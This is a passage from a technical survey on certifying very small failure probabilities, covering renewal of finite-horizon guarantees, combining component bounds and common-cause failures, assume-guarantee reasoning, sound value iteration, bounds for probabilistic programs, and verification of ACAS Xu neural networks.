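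Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, use the same division to certify systems with bounded noise whose distribution is unknown. They first find a region that no permitted noise can push the system out of. They then use noise samples to show, at a chosen confidence level, that the system probably reaches this region in a finite time without failing on the way. In the model, the system cannot fail after that, so the finite-time bound also holds over an infinite horizon.

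Small errors matter much more over an infinite horizon. Tkachev and Abate consider a system that can stay safe forever and add a tiny chance at each step of a jump that might land outside the safe region. However small that chance is, a jump out of the region eventually happens, so the probability of staying safe forever drops to 0. A finite model with a small error in every step therefore can't by itself support a guarantee over an infinite horizon.

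One remedy is to bound the risk in the distant future separately. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) gives conditions under which, for any chosen limit, there is a finite time after which the probability of failure is below that limit. A verifier can then bound the probability of failure before that time and add the limit to it.

### Renewing a guarantee

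Dalrymple proposes policies with finite-horizon guarantees and lists barrier certificates among the possible certificates. If a developer certifies such a policy for 100 steps at a time, a million steps take 10,000 certificates, and splitting a total risk of one in a million evenly leaves 10⁻¹⁰ for each.

Renewal can even make the bound looser. With exp(0.35*x*²), a single certificate covers a million steps of the example system with a bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. If the developer instead renews the certificate every 100 steps, provided |*x*| is at most 4 at the time, each window must allow for a start at 4 instead of 0. This raises the bound for each window to 3.3 × 10⁻¹³. The total over 10,000 windows is 3.3 × 10⁻⁹, about twice the single certificate's bound.

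In return, the developer can check the state regularly and stop the system if something looks wrong. But the state will sometimes be outside the range the certificate covers. Here |*x*| exceeds 4 at about one in 1,900 renewals, so a backup policy would have to take over about five times per million steps. Allowing renewals up to |*x*| = 5 reduces this to about once per seven million steps, but raises the total bound to 4 × 10⁻⁸. Allowing them up to 6 raises the bound to 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the one-in-a-million threshold.

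## Combining bounds on parts into a bound on the whole

A verifier can bound the risk from each component of a system separately and then combine the bounds, which avoids building one enormous model. How the bounds combine depends on whether harm requires one component to fail or several, and on how the failures are related.

### When any one failure causes harm

Suppose a system has a thousand components and the failure of any one can cause harm. The probability of harm is at most the sum of the components' failure probabilities, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for each keeps the total risk within one in a million. This bound holds however the failures are related. The sum is almost exact if the failures are independent, but a thousand times too high if the components always fail together, since the true risk is then 10⁻⁹.

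The shares don't have to be equal. A developer could allow 9 × 10⁻⁸ for each of the ten components hardest to analyse, which leaves about 10⁻¹⁰ for each of the other 990.

This split makes testing harder. At 95 percent confidence, showing that the whole system meets its limit of 10⁻⁶ takes about 3 million runs without a failure, while showing that a single component meets its limit of 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion. So the split helps only if the verifier can prove the component bounds.

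### When harm requires several failures

With safeguards, by contrast, harm occurs only if all of them fail. The table shows the probability of this when each safeguard fails 1 time in 100.

| Safeguards | Failures independent | 1% of failures shared | Nothing known about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | up to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | up to 10⁻² |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | up to 10⁻² |
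| 6 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | up to 10⁻² |

A shared failure (reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure) here means one whose cause disables every safeguard at once. If each safeguard fails with probability 0.01 and 1 percent of failures are shared, the probability of a shared failure is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, and adding safeguards can't reduce it. Four safeguards meet a threshold of one in a million only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 of their failures are shared. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the safeguards might all fail in the same situations, so the sound bound is no better than for one safeguard.

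Dalrymple and colleagues mention redundancy as a way to get stronger bounds. They note that if two components each fail with probability at most 1/*n*, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability at most 1/*n*², which is one in a million for *n* = 1,000. But if 1 percent of each component's failures are shared with the other, the bound rises to about 11 in a million.

Their two examples are a car that detects objects with lidar, cameras and radar, and a group of models that look for malicious inputs. In both, several parts could easily fail for the same reason. Heavy rain can degrade lidar and cameras together, and all three sensors may feed the same computer. Models trained on similar data may miss the same malicious inputs. Christian Szegedy, who also co-wrote the guaranteed-safe paper, reported with colleagues in 2013 that images altered to fool one neural network often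 fool another, even one trained on different examples.

Safeguards can fail together even if they have no parts or training data in common. Suppose three separately built detectors each miss 1 percent of malicious inputs. One input in 1,000 is unusually hard, and each detector has a 50 percent chance of missing it, independently of the others. All three then miss a malicious input with probability of at least

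0.001 × 0.5³ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴,

over a hundred times what multiplying their overall miss rates would give.

An attacker can make this worse by choosing the hard inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect many AI systems to face people or other AIs who try to break their safety measures. If the world model treats the attacker's input as a nondeterministic choice, the miss rate on typical inputs is irrelevant. A single input that gets past all the detectors every time makes the worst-case probability that they all miss equal to 1.

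### Certifying independence

Assuming independence is attractive partly because it seems to greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. About 410 runs without a failure for each of three safeguards would show, with 95 percent confidence overall, that each fails at most 1 time in 100. These roughly 1,200 runs, instead of 3 million, would then be enough to support a claim of one in a million, but only if the failures are independent, and the tests provide no evidence of that.

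A tester could avoid assuming independence by bounding three probabilities: that the first safeguard fails, that the second fails when the first has failed, and that the third fails when both others have. The product of these bounds is always a valid bound on the probability that all three fail. But even if the first two are independent, they fail together only once in 10,000 runs, so collecting 300 such cases takes 3 million runs. Switching off the first two would be quicker, but it would test the third in ordinary situations rather than in the ones that made the others fail.

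Proof is more promising. If two components in the world model share no inputs, random events or outside influences, their independence follows from the structure of the model. If they share something, the modeller can include it explicitly, but the proof covers only the common causes that the modeller includes. Suppose four safeguards use the same power supply, which fails with probability 10⁻⁷, and are otherwise independent. The total risk is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, well below the threshold.

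### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Most components also interact, so a verifier can't analyse one without knowing something about the others. Assume-guarantee reasoning handles this in two steps. The verifier first proves that one component has a property with at least a given probability, whatever its environment does. It then proves that the next component is safe in any environment that has this property with at least that probability. Together, the two proofs show that the combined system is safe.

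*Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2010) gives rules of this kind for systems with both random events and nondeterminism. In its example, a controller shuts down a device. The controller should send a warning first but skips it with probability 0.2. The device always shuts down correctly after a warning and fails with probability 0.1 without one. The verifier first proves that the controller sends the warning with probability at least 0.8, then proves that the device fails with probability at most 0.02 under any controller that meets that bound.

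In the second step, the verifier replaces the controller with an unknown environment that can send any signals. The worst environment for the device never sends a warning, which makes the device fail with probability 0.1, but it violates the assumption that a warning comes first at least 80 percent of the time. The verifier must therefore check whether any environment that satisfies this assumption could make the device fail more than 2 percent of the time. This is a multi-objective problem because the same environment has to meet both conditions. The probabilities of warning first and of failure both depend linearly on how often the environment takes each action in each state, so the verifier can use linear programming. In this example, the worst permitted environment makes the device fail exactly 2 percent of the time, so splitting the system does not loosen the bound.

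Other rules link a chain of components, each relying on the one before, or let two components rely on each other in a limited way. For components that exchange no signals, a further rule multiplies their failure probabilities. It is sound if each component meets its bound in every environment. But the rule as published also lets each component rely on an assumption, and then the product can be too low. Take two copies of the device, each with its own signals, and assume that each gets a warning at least 80 percent of the time. An environment that controls both could withhold both warnings in the same 20 percent of runs. Both devices would then fail with probability

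0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002,

five times the 0.0004 that the rule gives. The environment acts as a common cause.

### Savings and looseness in two case studies

Kwiatkowska and colleagues first tested their method on a protocol that uses random coin flips to help several computers agree on a decision. They bounded the probability that the computers fail to agree within a given number of rounds. For a version with three computers and 150 million states, analysing the whole model took 22 hours, while the compositional method took just over six minutes and gave the same answer. Another version had 2 billion states, too many to analyse as a whole in the available memory, but the compositional method finished in about eight minutes. For two computers, the smallest probability was 2 in a million, and both methods gave that value.

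The second case study was Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a new device choose its own network address. The device sends several probes to check that no other device is using the address. The table shows the probability that the device ends up with an address already in use.

| Probes | Full model | Compositional bound | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 16 |
| 4 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 425 |
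| 6 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,600 |
| 8 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9,500 |

With four or more probes, the protocol meets a threshold of one in a million, but the compositional bound never does. With eight probes, the true probability is about a thousand times below the threshold, while the bound is nine times above it. The compositional method took 108 seconds instead of 592, but relying on its bound would have meant rejecting a safe system. For a different property, that the device gets an address within a set time, one bound was only four times too high, at 8.1 × 10⁻⁸, but the method took nearly three times as long as analysing the full model.

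An assumption can make the combined bound loose because it leaves out most of what is true about the environment. Suppose an assumption fails with probability 10⁻⁴, and only one failure in a thousand leads to harm. If the contract gives only the failure probability, the verifier must allow for every failure being harmful, so the bound on harm is 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁷.

The verifier can also estimate how much precision has been lost. Kwiatkowska and colleagues combine the second component's behaviour in the worst case they found with the real first component, then calculate the probability of failure, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk. *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) later added more rules.

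### Systems made of stages

Combining components is easier when they operate one after another. If a stage involves no choices, the verifier can summarise it by the probability of reaching each exit from each entrance. A stage with two entrances and two exits needs only four numbers, even if it has a million internal states.

*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to Markov decision processes (MDPs), models in which someone chooses an action in each state and chance determines the next state. String diagrams show how the exits of one stage connect to the entrances of others, including loops. The paper's program analysed models with about 100 million to a billion states in 6 to 130 seconds on a laptop. One benchmark describes a patrol through rooms, floors, buildings and a neighbourhood. PRISM, a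 standard tool that analyses the whole model, failed to finish one of the patrol models in 20 minutes, while the new program took 22 seconds.

Much of this speed came from the program analysing identical rooms only once. When the researchers disguised some of the copies so that each needed its own analysis, the running time rose roughly in proportion. Splitting a model too finely also slowed the analysis. A model of packet transmission took one to three seconds to analyse when split into 50 batches, about a minute when left whole, and more than 20 minutes when split into single states. These benchmarks measured expected rewards instead of rare failures, although the method also calculates the probability of reaching each exit.

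Choices complicate the summary. In a small example, one way of choosing leads to the first exit with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.4, while another gives 0.3 and 0.1. The second way of choosing is more dangerous if the first exit leads to harm 1 percent of the time and the second exit 0.1 percent, but the first way is more dangerous if those risks are swapped. The summary must keep both options until the risk after each exit is known, and the number of options can grow very quickly.

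Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, deal with this by approximating the set of best trade-offs between exits from above and below. This gives sound upper and lower bounds. They report tight results for models with billions of states and billions of possible strategies. However, their error target is absolute, so a claim of one in a million would require setting it below one in a million.

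Learned controllers can also work in stages. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to steer a point through nine rooms without touching the walls, while random noise disturbed its movement. They couldn't certify any policy trained on the whole task. They then split the task into shorter trips between rooms and certified success probabilities of 57.7 to 75.1 percent for the trips they could verify. The best certified route had three trips and an overall success probability of at least 33.0 percent.

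Multiplying these probabilities doesn't require independence, because the guarantee for each trip holds from every point where the previous trip may end. But an upper bound of 67 percent on failure is far above one in a million. The actual risk may be much lower, since none of the plotted sample runs of the policies for these three trips touched a wall. Certifying a total risk of one in a million for three trips would require an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ on the failure probability of each.

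### Weakly coupled networks

Components that run at the same time are harder to combine. Watanabe and colleagues leave them out of their 2023 method because the summaries would have to contain much more information than exit probabilities. Barrier certificates can sometimes handle them if each component has only a small effect on its neighbours.

Take a thousand copies of the example system from the discussion of time horizons and connect them in a ring, so that each also responds to the one before it:

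*x*ᵢ′ = 0.4*x*ᵢ + 0.1*x*ᵢ₋₁ + *w*ᵢ.

All start at 0, and the ring fails if any |*x*ᵢ| reaches 10 within 100 steps. A grid over a thousand variables would be impossibly large, but the verifier can use exp(*x*²/4) as the danger score for each unit and add up the scores. A unit's expected next score is at most √2 times a weighted average of exp(*x*²/8) for itself and its neighbour, with weights of 80 and 20 percent. Around the ring these weights add up to 1 for every unit, so the total score rises by at most 0.414 per unit per step, as in the single system. The probability of failure is therefore at most

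(1,000 + 0.414 × 1,000 × 100) / (7.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻⁷.

The bound for the whole ring is a thousand times the bound for one unit but still below one in a million, and it holds even if the noise in different units is correlated. Checking the certificate takes no more work for a larger ring, because every unit satisfies the same condition.

If the effect of the neighbour rises from 0.1 to 0.7, each unit is still stable alone, but a disturbance that pushes all of them the same way grows by 10 percent per step, and the ring almost certainly fails within 100 steps. Certificates for separate components therefore need an extra condition that limits the coupling, often called a small-gain condition. Abolfazl Lavaei, Sadegh Soudjani, Majid Zamani and others have developed compositional certificates for networks of random systems based on conditions like this.

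Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general algebra for combining a related kind of certificate. A Lyapunov function is a score that falls as a system returns to its resting point. Each component's certificate includes an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Connecting components reduces the rate at which the score falls by an amount called the slack, and the slacks add up as the system grows. The combined certificate proves stability only if the score still falls after the total slack is subtracted. ARIA, which funds Dalrymple's programme, supported the work. It is purely theoretical so far, and its main results on Lyapunov functions concern systems without randomness. Capucci and Myers plan to extend it to certificates that bound probabilities.

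### Where the difficulty goes

Compositional verification avoids exponential growth in the number of states when the components exchange little information. Twenty components with 100 states each have 10⁴⁰ combined states, but a verifier that checks them one at a time needs only 20 small models, each joining one component to a short description of its neighbours, called a contract. If two neighbours exchange one yes-or-no signal per step, the contract may need only a few states, but with 100 such signals there are about 10³⁰ possible messages per step, and an accurate contract may be as complicated as the component it replaces.

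Users of the 2010 method also had to write the contracts by hand, as Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker note in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*. Their paper uses a learning algorithm called L* to generate them automatically. A contract must be weak enough for one component to satisfy and strong enough to keep the next one safe, and there may be no short contract that does both.

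Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues studied an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline of a taxiway. Their method analyses the rest of the system without the network and infers which sequences of network outputs would keep the aircraft safe. This replaces a question about camera images with a much simpler one about the network's estimates of position and heading. But to certify a tiny risk for the whole aircraft, a verifier would still have to bound the probability that the network produces a sequence outside this safe set, which requires a model of the images the camera will see.

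## Bounds achieved on finite models and probabilistic programs

Published tools have certified upper bounds far below one in a million, often in about a second on a desktop computer. Nearly all of these bounds are for short programs in which harm requires a long run of unfavorable random outcomes. For a model with finitely many states, a tool can get as close to the true probability as the user wants, if the model fits in memory and the tool stops at the right time.

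### When value iteration stops too early

Many model checkers use value iteration, which repeats the averaging step of dynamic programming and takes the riskiest option wherever the model allows a choice. Harmful states keep a value of 1, and all others start at 0. After *n* rounds, a state's value is the worst-case probability of reaching harm within *n* steps, so the values rise towards the true probability from below. Traditionally, the checker stops when a round changes no value by more than a small amount, such as 10⁻⁶.

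Suppose that in each hour of operation a machine causes an accident with probability 10⁻⁸ and retires safely with probability 10⁻³. The probability that it ever causes an accident is about 10⁻⁵. The first round of value iteration raises the machine's value from 0 to 10⁻⁸. This change is smaller than the tool's stopping cutoff of 10⁻⁶, so the tool stops and reports 10⁻⁸, which is a thousand times too low. The machine appears to meet a one-in-a-million threshold, although its true risk is ten times that.

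A relative test, which compares each change with the current value, works much better on this machine but can fail on a slower one. If both hourly probabilities are a million times smaller, the true risk is still 10⁻⁵. After a million rounds the value is about 10⁻⁸, and each round adds a millionth of that. A tool with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would therefore stop at about the same wrong answer.

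### Sound ways to stop

Interval iteration, which two research groups published in 2014, adds a second set of values that starts at 1 and falls towards the true probability. The tool stops when the two sets are close enough, and the upper values are valid upper bounds no matter when it stops.

A safer version of the machine has an hourly accident probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a true risk of 10⁻⁷. Its upper value after *n* rounds is the probability that it has already caused an accident plus the probability that it is still running. This value falls below one in a million after about 13,900 rounds, and the error falls to 1 percent of the true risk after about 20,700. Extra precision takes relatively few additional rounds because the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, but a machine that retired a million times more slowly would need a million times as many rounds.

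The upper values can also get stuck. If an operator can switch back and forth between two harmless states forever, each state can keep a value of 1 because the other has a value of 1. Tools avoid this by finding such loops and merging their states before the computation starts.

Sound value iteration, which Tim Quatmann and Joost-Pieter Katoen introduced in 2018, often needs fewer rounds. It records the probability that a run has reached harm and the probability that its outcome is still undecided. After one hour, the safer machine has caused an accident with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and has stopped for either reason with probability about 10⁻³. Every later hour is the same, so a single round is enough to calculate the share of stops that are accidents, which is 10⁻¹⁰/10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. In a model with many states, the method must use the worst such ratio across all states, so it usually takes longer.

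Arnd Hartmanns and Benjamin Kaminski's optimistic value iteration (2020) runs ordinary value iteration and then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result. If one more round raises none of the guessed values, the guess is a proven upper bound. Otherwise the tool continues iterating and guesses again later. When the system's risk is far below the safety threshold, much cruder guesses are enough. For the safer machine, a guess of 10⁻⁶ works immediately.

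The tolerance should be relative here too. With an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a true probability of 10⁻⁷ could get an upper bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the one-in-a-million threshold. The 2020 round of QComp, a friendly competition for tools that analyse probabilistic models, had separate tracks for different strengths of guarantee, from exact answers to answers that are usually within a tolerance.

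Older results for small probabilities may not be sound upper bounds. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' analysis of the full Zeroconf model gave a probability of 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it dates from 2010, before interval iteration was introduced. Unless their tool solved the equations exactly, that figure approximates the model's probability from below and may be too low.

### Checkable answers for finite models

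A sound method can still give a wrong answer if the software has a bug. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of error in model checkers: programming mistakes, algorithms that are unintentionally unsound, rounding, and faults in outside software such as commercial optimisers. Its solution is to have the model checker produce a certificate.

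To certify an upper bound, the tool supplies one number for each state. The checker confirms that harmful states have the value 1 and that one round of value iteration raises none of the numbers. For the safer machine, 2 × 10⁻⁷ is a valid certificate, because one round gives

10⁻¹⁰ + 0.999 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.999 × 10⁻⁷.

This is twice the true risk but well below one in a million.

Certifying a lower bound takes more work. Two harmless states that lead only to each other could both be assigned a value of 1, and a round of iteration would not lower it. The certificate must therefore also include a distance for each state, which proves that harm is reachable. Showing that a risk is below a safety threshold requires only the simpler upper-bound certificate.

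Chatterjee and colleagues proved their certificates sound in a proof assistant and generated a verified checker from the proof. Certificates exist for every finite Markov decision process, including those with loops that earlier proposals excluded. The researchers also added certificate production to Storm, a widely used model checker, and report little overhead. They used Storm to formally certify, for the first time, the reference answers in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection of test models.

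The certificate contains one number per state, so a model with 150 million states needs 150 million numbers. Programs with unbounded counters or continuous variables have infinitely many states, so they need a different kind of bound.

### Programs with moderate answers

A probabilistic program is ordinary code that can also draw random values. In 2013 Sriram Sankaranarayanan, Aleksandar Chakarov and Sumit Gulwani published a tool that bounds the probability of an event in such a program by examining only some of the paths through the code. If those paths have a total probability of at least 1 − *c*, and the event occurs on them with probability at most *b*, the total probability of the event is at most *b* + *c*. The tool can therefore certify a risk below one in a million only if the unexamined paths have a combined probability below one in a million.

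Beutner and colleagues compared their tool, GuBPI, with the 2013 tool on 18 queries. The table shows each tool's lower and upper bounds for five of them.

| Query | 2013 tool | Time | GuBPI | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tug-of-war, first query | 0.6126 to 0.6227 | 1.3 s | 0.6134 to 0.6135 | 0.7 s |
| Herman protocol, 3 processes | 0.3750 to 0.4091 | 0.5 s | 0.3749 to 0.3751 | 124 s |
| ex-fig6, fourth query | 0.4400 to 3.0956 | 4.0 s | 0.8682 to 0.9666 | 27 s |
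| ex-cart, third query | 0 to 0.1150 | 0.2 s | 0 to 0.0001 | 67 s |
| ex-ckd-epi-s, first query | 0.5515 to 0.5632 | 0.2 s | 0.0003 to 0.0004 | 0.9 s |

For the tug-of-war query, a gap of 0.01 is good enough for most purposes, but even GuBPI's gap of 0.0001 is a hundred times the one-in-a-million threshold. Neither tool gives an upper bound below that threshold for any of the 18 queries. The cart query comes closest. Its true probability might be 0, but GuBPI's upper bound is 0.0001, which is still above the threshold.

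The two tools in the last row contradict each other on four of the 18 queries, where their ranges don't overlap. Either one tool is wrong or the two teams analysed slightly different programs. Beutner and colleagues ran a million simulations for the contradictions they flagged, and the results fell within GuBPI's range. Checking whether a probability is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁵ would take far more runs, so independently checkable certificates are more valuable for tiny probabilities.

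GuBPI handles a wider range of programs than the 2013 tool, including recursive ones and ones that condition on observed data, but it runs more slowly. It took 39 seconds on a one-dimensional statistical model, four hours on the two-dimensional version, and 84 minutes on the recursive lost-pedestrian program.

Ignoring paths is also riskier when a program uses observed data, because the program can weight each path by how well it fits the data, and the total weight of the unexplored paths may be unlimited. In that case, the 2013 approach could give no upper bound except infinity. GuBPI instead calculates a range for the weight of every path, including those it doesn't follow to the end.

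*Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* (2023) later improved on GuBPI's results. According to *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024), the 2023 method's reported speed-ups over GuBPI were at most 15-fold, and the method can handle some programs whose weights grow without limit as a loop repeats.

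### Programs with tiny answers

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) report the smallest published bounds in *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs*. They search for exponential certificates, which resemble the exponential danger scores for long-running systems and also need checking for only one step of the program.

One of their programs is a race between a tortoise and a hare. The tortoise starts at position 40 and moves one unit per round. The hare starts at 0 and moves two units with probability one half, and otherwise rests. The tool bounds the probability that the hare gets to 100 before the tortoise does. A suitable certificate is

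exp(31.79 − 1.187*x* + 0.857*y*),

where *x* is the tortoise's position and *y* is the hare's. Its expected value never rises from one round to the next, and it is at least 1 whenever the hare has won. Its starting value, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, is therefore an upper bound on the hare's chance of winning. The paper prints the hare's coefficient as 4.26, apparently by mistake, because the certificate's expected value would then rise more than 700-fold in a single round. A certificate checker would catch this error immediately.

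The true probability is easy to calculate here. The hare must jump at least 50 times in 59 rounds, which has probability 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, so the bound is 5.8 times too high. The next table lists this bound and others for which the true probability is known. In the table's random walk, each step goes forward with probability 0.75 and back with probability 0.25, and the event is taking too long to get 100 steps ahead.

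| Program and event | True value | Upper bound | Looseness ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, tortoise starts at 35 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 | 0.8 s |
| Race, tortoise starts at 40 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 | 0.9 s |
| Race, tortoise starts at 45 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.5 | 0.7 s |
| Walk takes over 400 steps | 9.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 23 | 0.6 s |
| Walk takes over 500 steps | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 35 | 0.6 s |
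| Walk takes over 600 steps | 9.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 49 | 0.7 s |
| Retransmission protocol | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 | 0.6 s |
| Two linked counters | 0 | 0.0071 | infinite | 2.4 s |

The last two rows come from Zaiser and colleagues and give the expected value of a program's output instead of a probability. The output is a non-negative whole number, so an upper bound on its expected value is also an upper bound on the probability that it isn't 0.

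In the six rows from Wang and colleagues, the looseness ratio stays modest even when the probability is extremely small. As the true probability for the random walk falls by a factor of about 100 billion, the ratio only doubles. The method finds the best certificate whose exponent is linear in the program's variables, so noticeably tighter bounds would require a different kind of certificate rather than a longer search. For systems like the race, a ratio of 5.8 means the true probability must be below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the certified bound to fall below one in a million.

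The paper gives upper bounds for 27 cases, each computed in less than two seconds, and 22 of them are below one in a million. The smallest, for a random walk in three dimensions, is 10⁻³²³⁰, compared with 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ from earlier methods. A bound as small as 10⁻³²³⁰ matters little in practice, because any error in the model would be far more likely. Of the 24 cases with an earlier result, 11 already had a bound below one in a million, and the new method increased that number to 20. A second method in the same paper, which is faster in theory but was slower in these tests, gives bounds below one in a million for 15 of the 27 cases.

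In another example, a random walk runs on unreliable hardware that fails with probability 10⁻⁷ per step. The walk takes 198 steps on average, so the risk of a hardware failure is about 1.98 × 10⁻⁵. The tool's bound is almost exactly the same, so it exceeds one in a million because the system itself is too risky. To meet the threshold, the designer would need better hardware or a shorter program.

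For these results, Wang and colleagues wrote the invariants by hand. An invariant is a condition that must hold every time the program reaches a given line, and a false one would make the bound unsound. Wang and colleagues also found the certificates with a numerical optimiser, which can introduce rounding errors, so a regulator would want to check the final inequalities in exact arithmetic.

### Programs with loops

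Zaiser and colleagues check their inequalities exactly. Their tool, Diabolo, offers two methods for bounding programs that use whole numbers, loops and observations.

The simpler method caps the number of loop rounds and counts every longer run as possible harm, much like a cap on the number of random draws. It takes longer when each round is unlikely to end the loop. If each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending it, the cap must be about 13,800 rounds to bring the probability of a longer run below one in a million.

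Observations make this harder, because the tool must divide by the probability that they occur. In one example, a player throws a die until it shows a 6, and the program keeps only games in which every throw is even. These make up a quarter of all games, so the division multiplies any leftover probability by four. If the observations had probability one in a million, the leftover would have to be below 10⁻¹² to support a threshold of one in a million. On the die program, this method produced the same bounds as GuBPI in 0.0008 seconds, while GuBPI took 156 seconds.

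The more elaborate method searches for a distribution that shrinks by at least a fixed factor with each further pass through the loop. The contributions of all later passes then form a geometric series with a finite sum. The method also bounds expected values, including upper bounds for outputs with no maximum, which the simpler method can't provide. It found bounds for 37 of 43 test programs. No such bound exists for five of the others, and the remaining one timed out.

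Most of those 37 programs have moderate answers, and the bounds are usually close. For the die program, the expected number of throws is 1.5, and Diabolo bounds it between 1.499 and 1.501. The bounds are looser for random walks. In one dimension, the true expected value is 2 and the upper bound is 2.54. The lower and upper bounds are 7.4 and 100 in two dimensions, and 9.4 and 685,000 in three. The three-dimensional case took almost five minutes, although the tool followed its loop for fewer rounds.

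The program with two linked counters in the table fails for a different reason. It increases both counters together a random number of times, then decreases them together until they reach 0. Diabolo's distributions can't fully represent the fact that large values of the two counters always match, so its bound includes cases where one counter reaches 0 first. The bound of 0.0071 is about 7,000 times the one-in-a-million threshold, even though the true value is 0. Following the loop for more rounds would lower the bound.

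Of the 37 programs, only the retransmission protocol has a positive bound below one in a million. The sender resends a lost message several times before giving up, so a transfer fails only after repeated losses.

### What the smallest bounds have in common

GuBPI's 18 queries, Wang and colleagues' 27 cases and Diabolo's 37 programs make 82 results. The upper bound is below one in a million for 23 of these, 22 of them from a single paper. The programs selected for that paper are ones in which the probability of the event falls exponentially, while the other two papers mostly tested ordinary statistical programs, so the totals don't show which tool is best.

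In the race and the random walks, the system drifts away from the event, and only a long series of mostly independent bad draws can overcome the drift. The retransmission protocol similarly fails only after several losses in a row. An exponential certificate fits this pattern well because each further bad draw multiplies the probability by a factor below 1.

The programs behind the 22 bounds are also simple. Each step changes the variables by a linear formula, and the random draws have known distributions with light tails. None of the 23 programs contains nondeterminism. Wang and colleagues exclude it, and Zaiser and colleagues leave it for future work. Finite-model tools can handle nondeterminism, but a model with human operators or attackers would first have to be expressed as a finite list of states.

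## Bounds achieved on neural networks and learned controllers

The smallest published bounds are for programs that follow short rules written by a person. A neural network learns its behavior from training, and usually no short formula describes which inputs make it fail. Researchers have still certified failure bounds of one in a million for small neural controllers with two or three state variables. For networks that process random inputs without feedback, bounds on a standard aircraft benchmark range from about 1 in 350 to 1 in 40, largely because these networks actually break the tested rule that often.

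### Networks with random inputs

Boetius and colleagues' method divides the inputs into boxes and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation. The upper bound is the total probability of all boxes not yet proven safe, and the lower bound is the total for boxes where every input is proven to cause a violation. The gap between them is the probability of the undecided boxes. To choose which input variable to split a box along, the method runs a quick interval calculation for each variable and picks the one that seems likely to tighten the output range most.

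They tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and six layers of 50 neurons. Under the tested rule, "clear of conflict" must never be the network's worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The table shows how often three of the networks break this rule when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

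| Network | Exact rate | Bounds after 10 seconds | Bounds after 1 minute | Bounds after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 1.43% | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% |
| N4,9 | 0.15% | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% |
| N5,8 | 2.20% | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% |

After an hour of computation on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, each upper bound is less than twice the exact rate. The lower bounds prove that no method could certify these networks below one in a million, because even N4,9, the best of the three, breaks the rule at least 800 times that often. These rates aren't probabilities of harm per flight, because real encounters between aircraft are not uniformly distributed.

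Certifying a much safer network would require a much smaller gap. The smallest gap in the table is 0.21 percent, about 2,100 times the one-in-a-million threshold. Increasing the running time from one minute to one hour shrank the gap by a factor of about 2.6 for two of the networks and 7 for N4,9. The general rate that Bernard and colleagues proved predicts a factor of 2.8 for 60 times the work on a problem with five variables. The gap for N4,9 may have shrunk faster because its failure region is smaller and has less boundary to resolve.

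Earlier tools were slower or gave weaker guarantees. ProVe_SLR, which calculated the exact rates in the table, took 4.5 to 12.5 hours on more powerful hardware. ε-ProVe took 20 to 65 seconds to find upper bounds that hold with 99.9 percent confidence. For two of the three networks, Boetius and colleagues found a tighter sound bound within 10 seconds. SpaceScanner took 33 minutes on average to bound how small changes to two of the five inputs affect a network's advice. The new method took 21 seconds on the same kind of problem.

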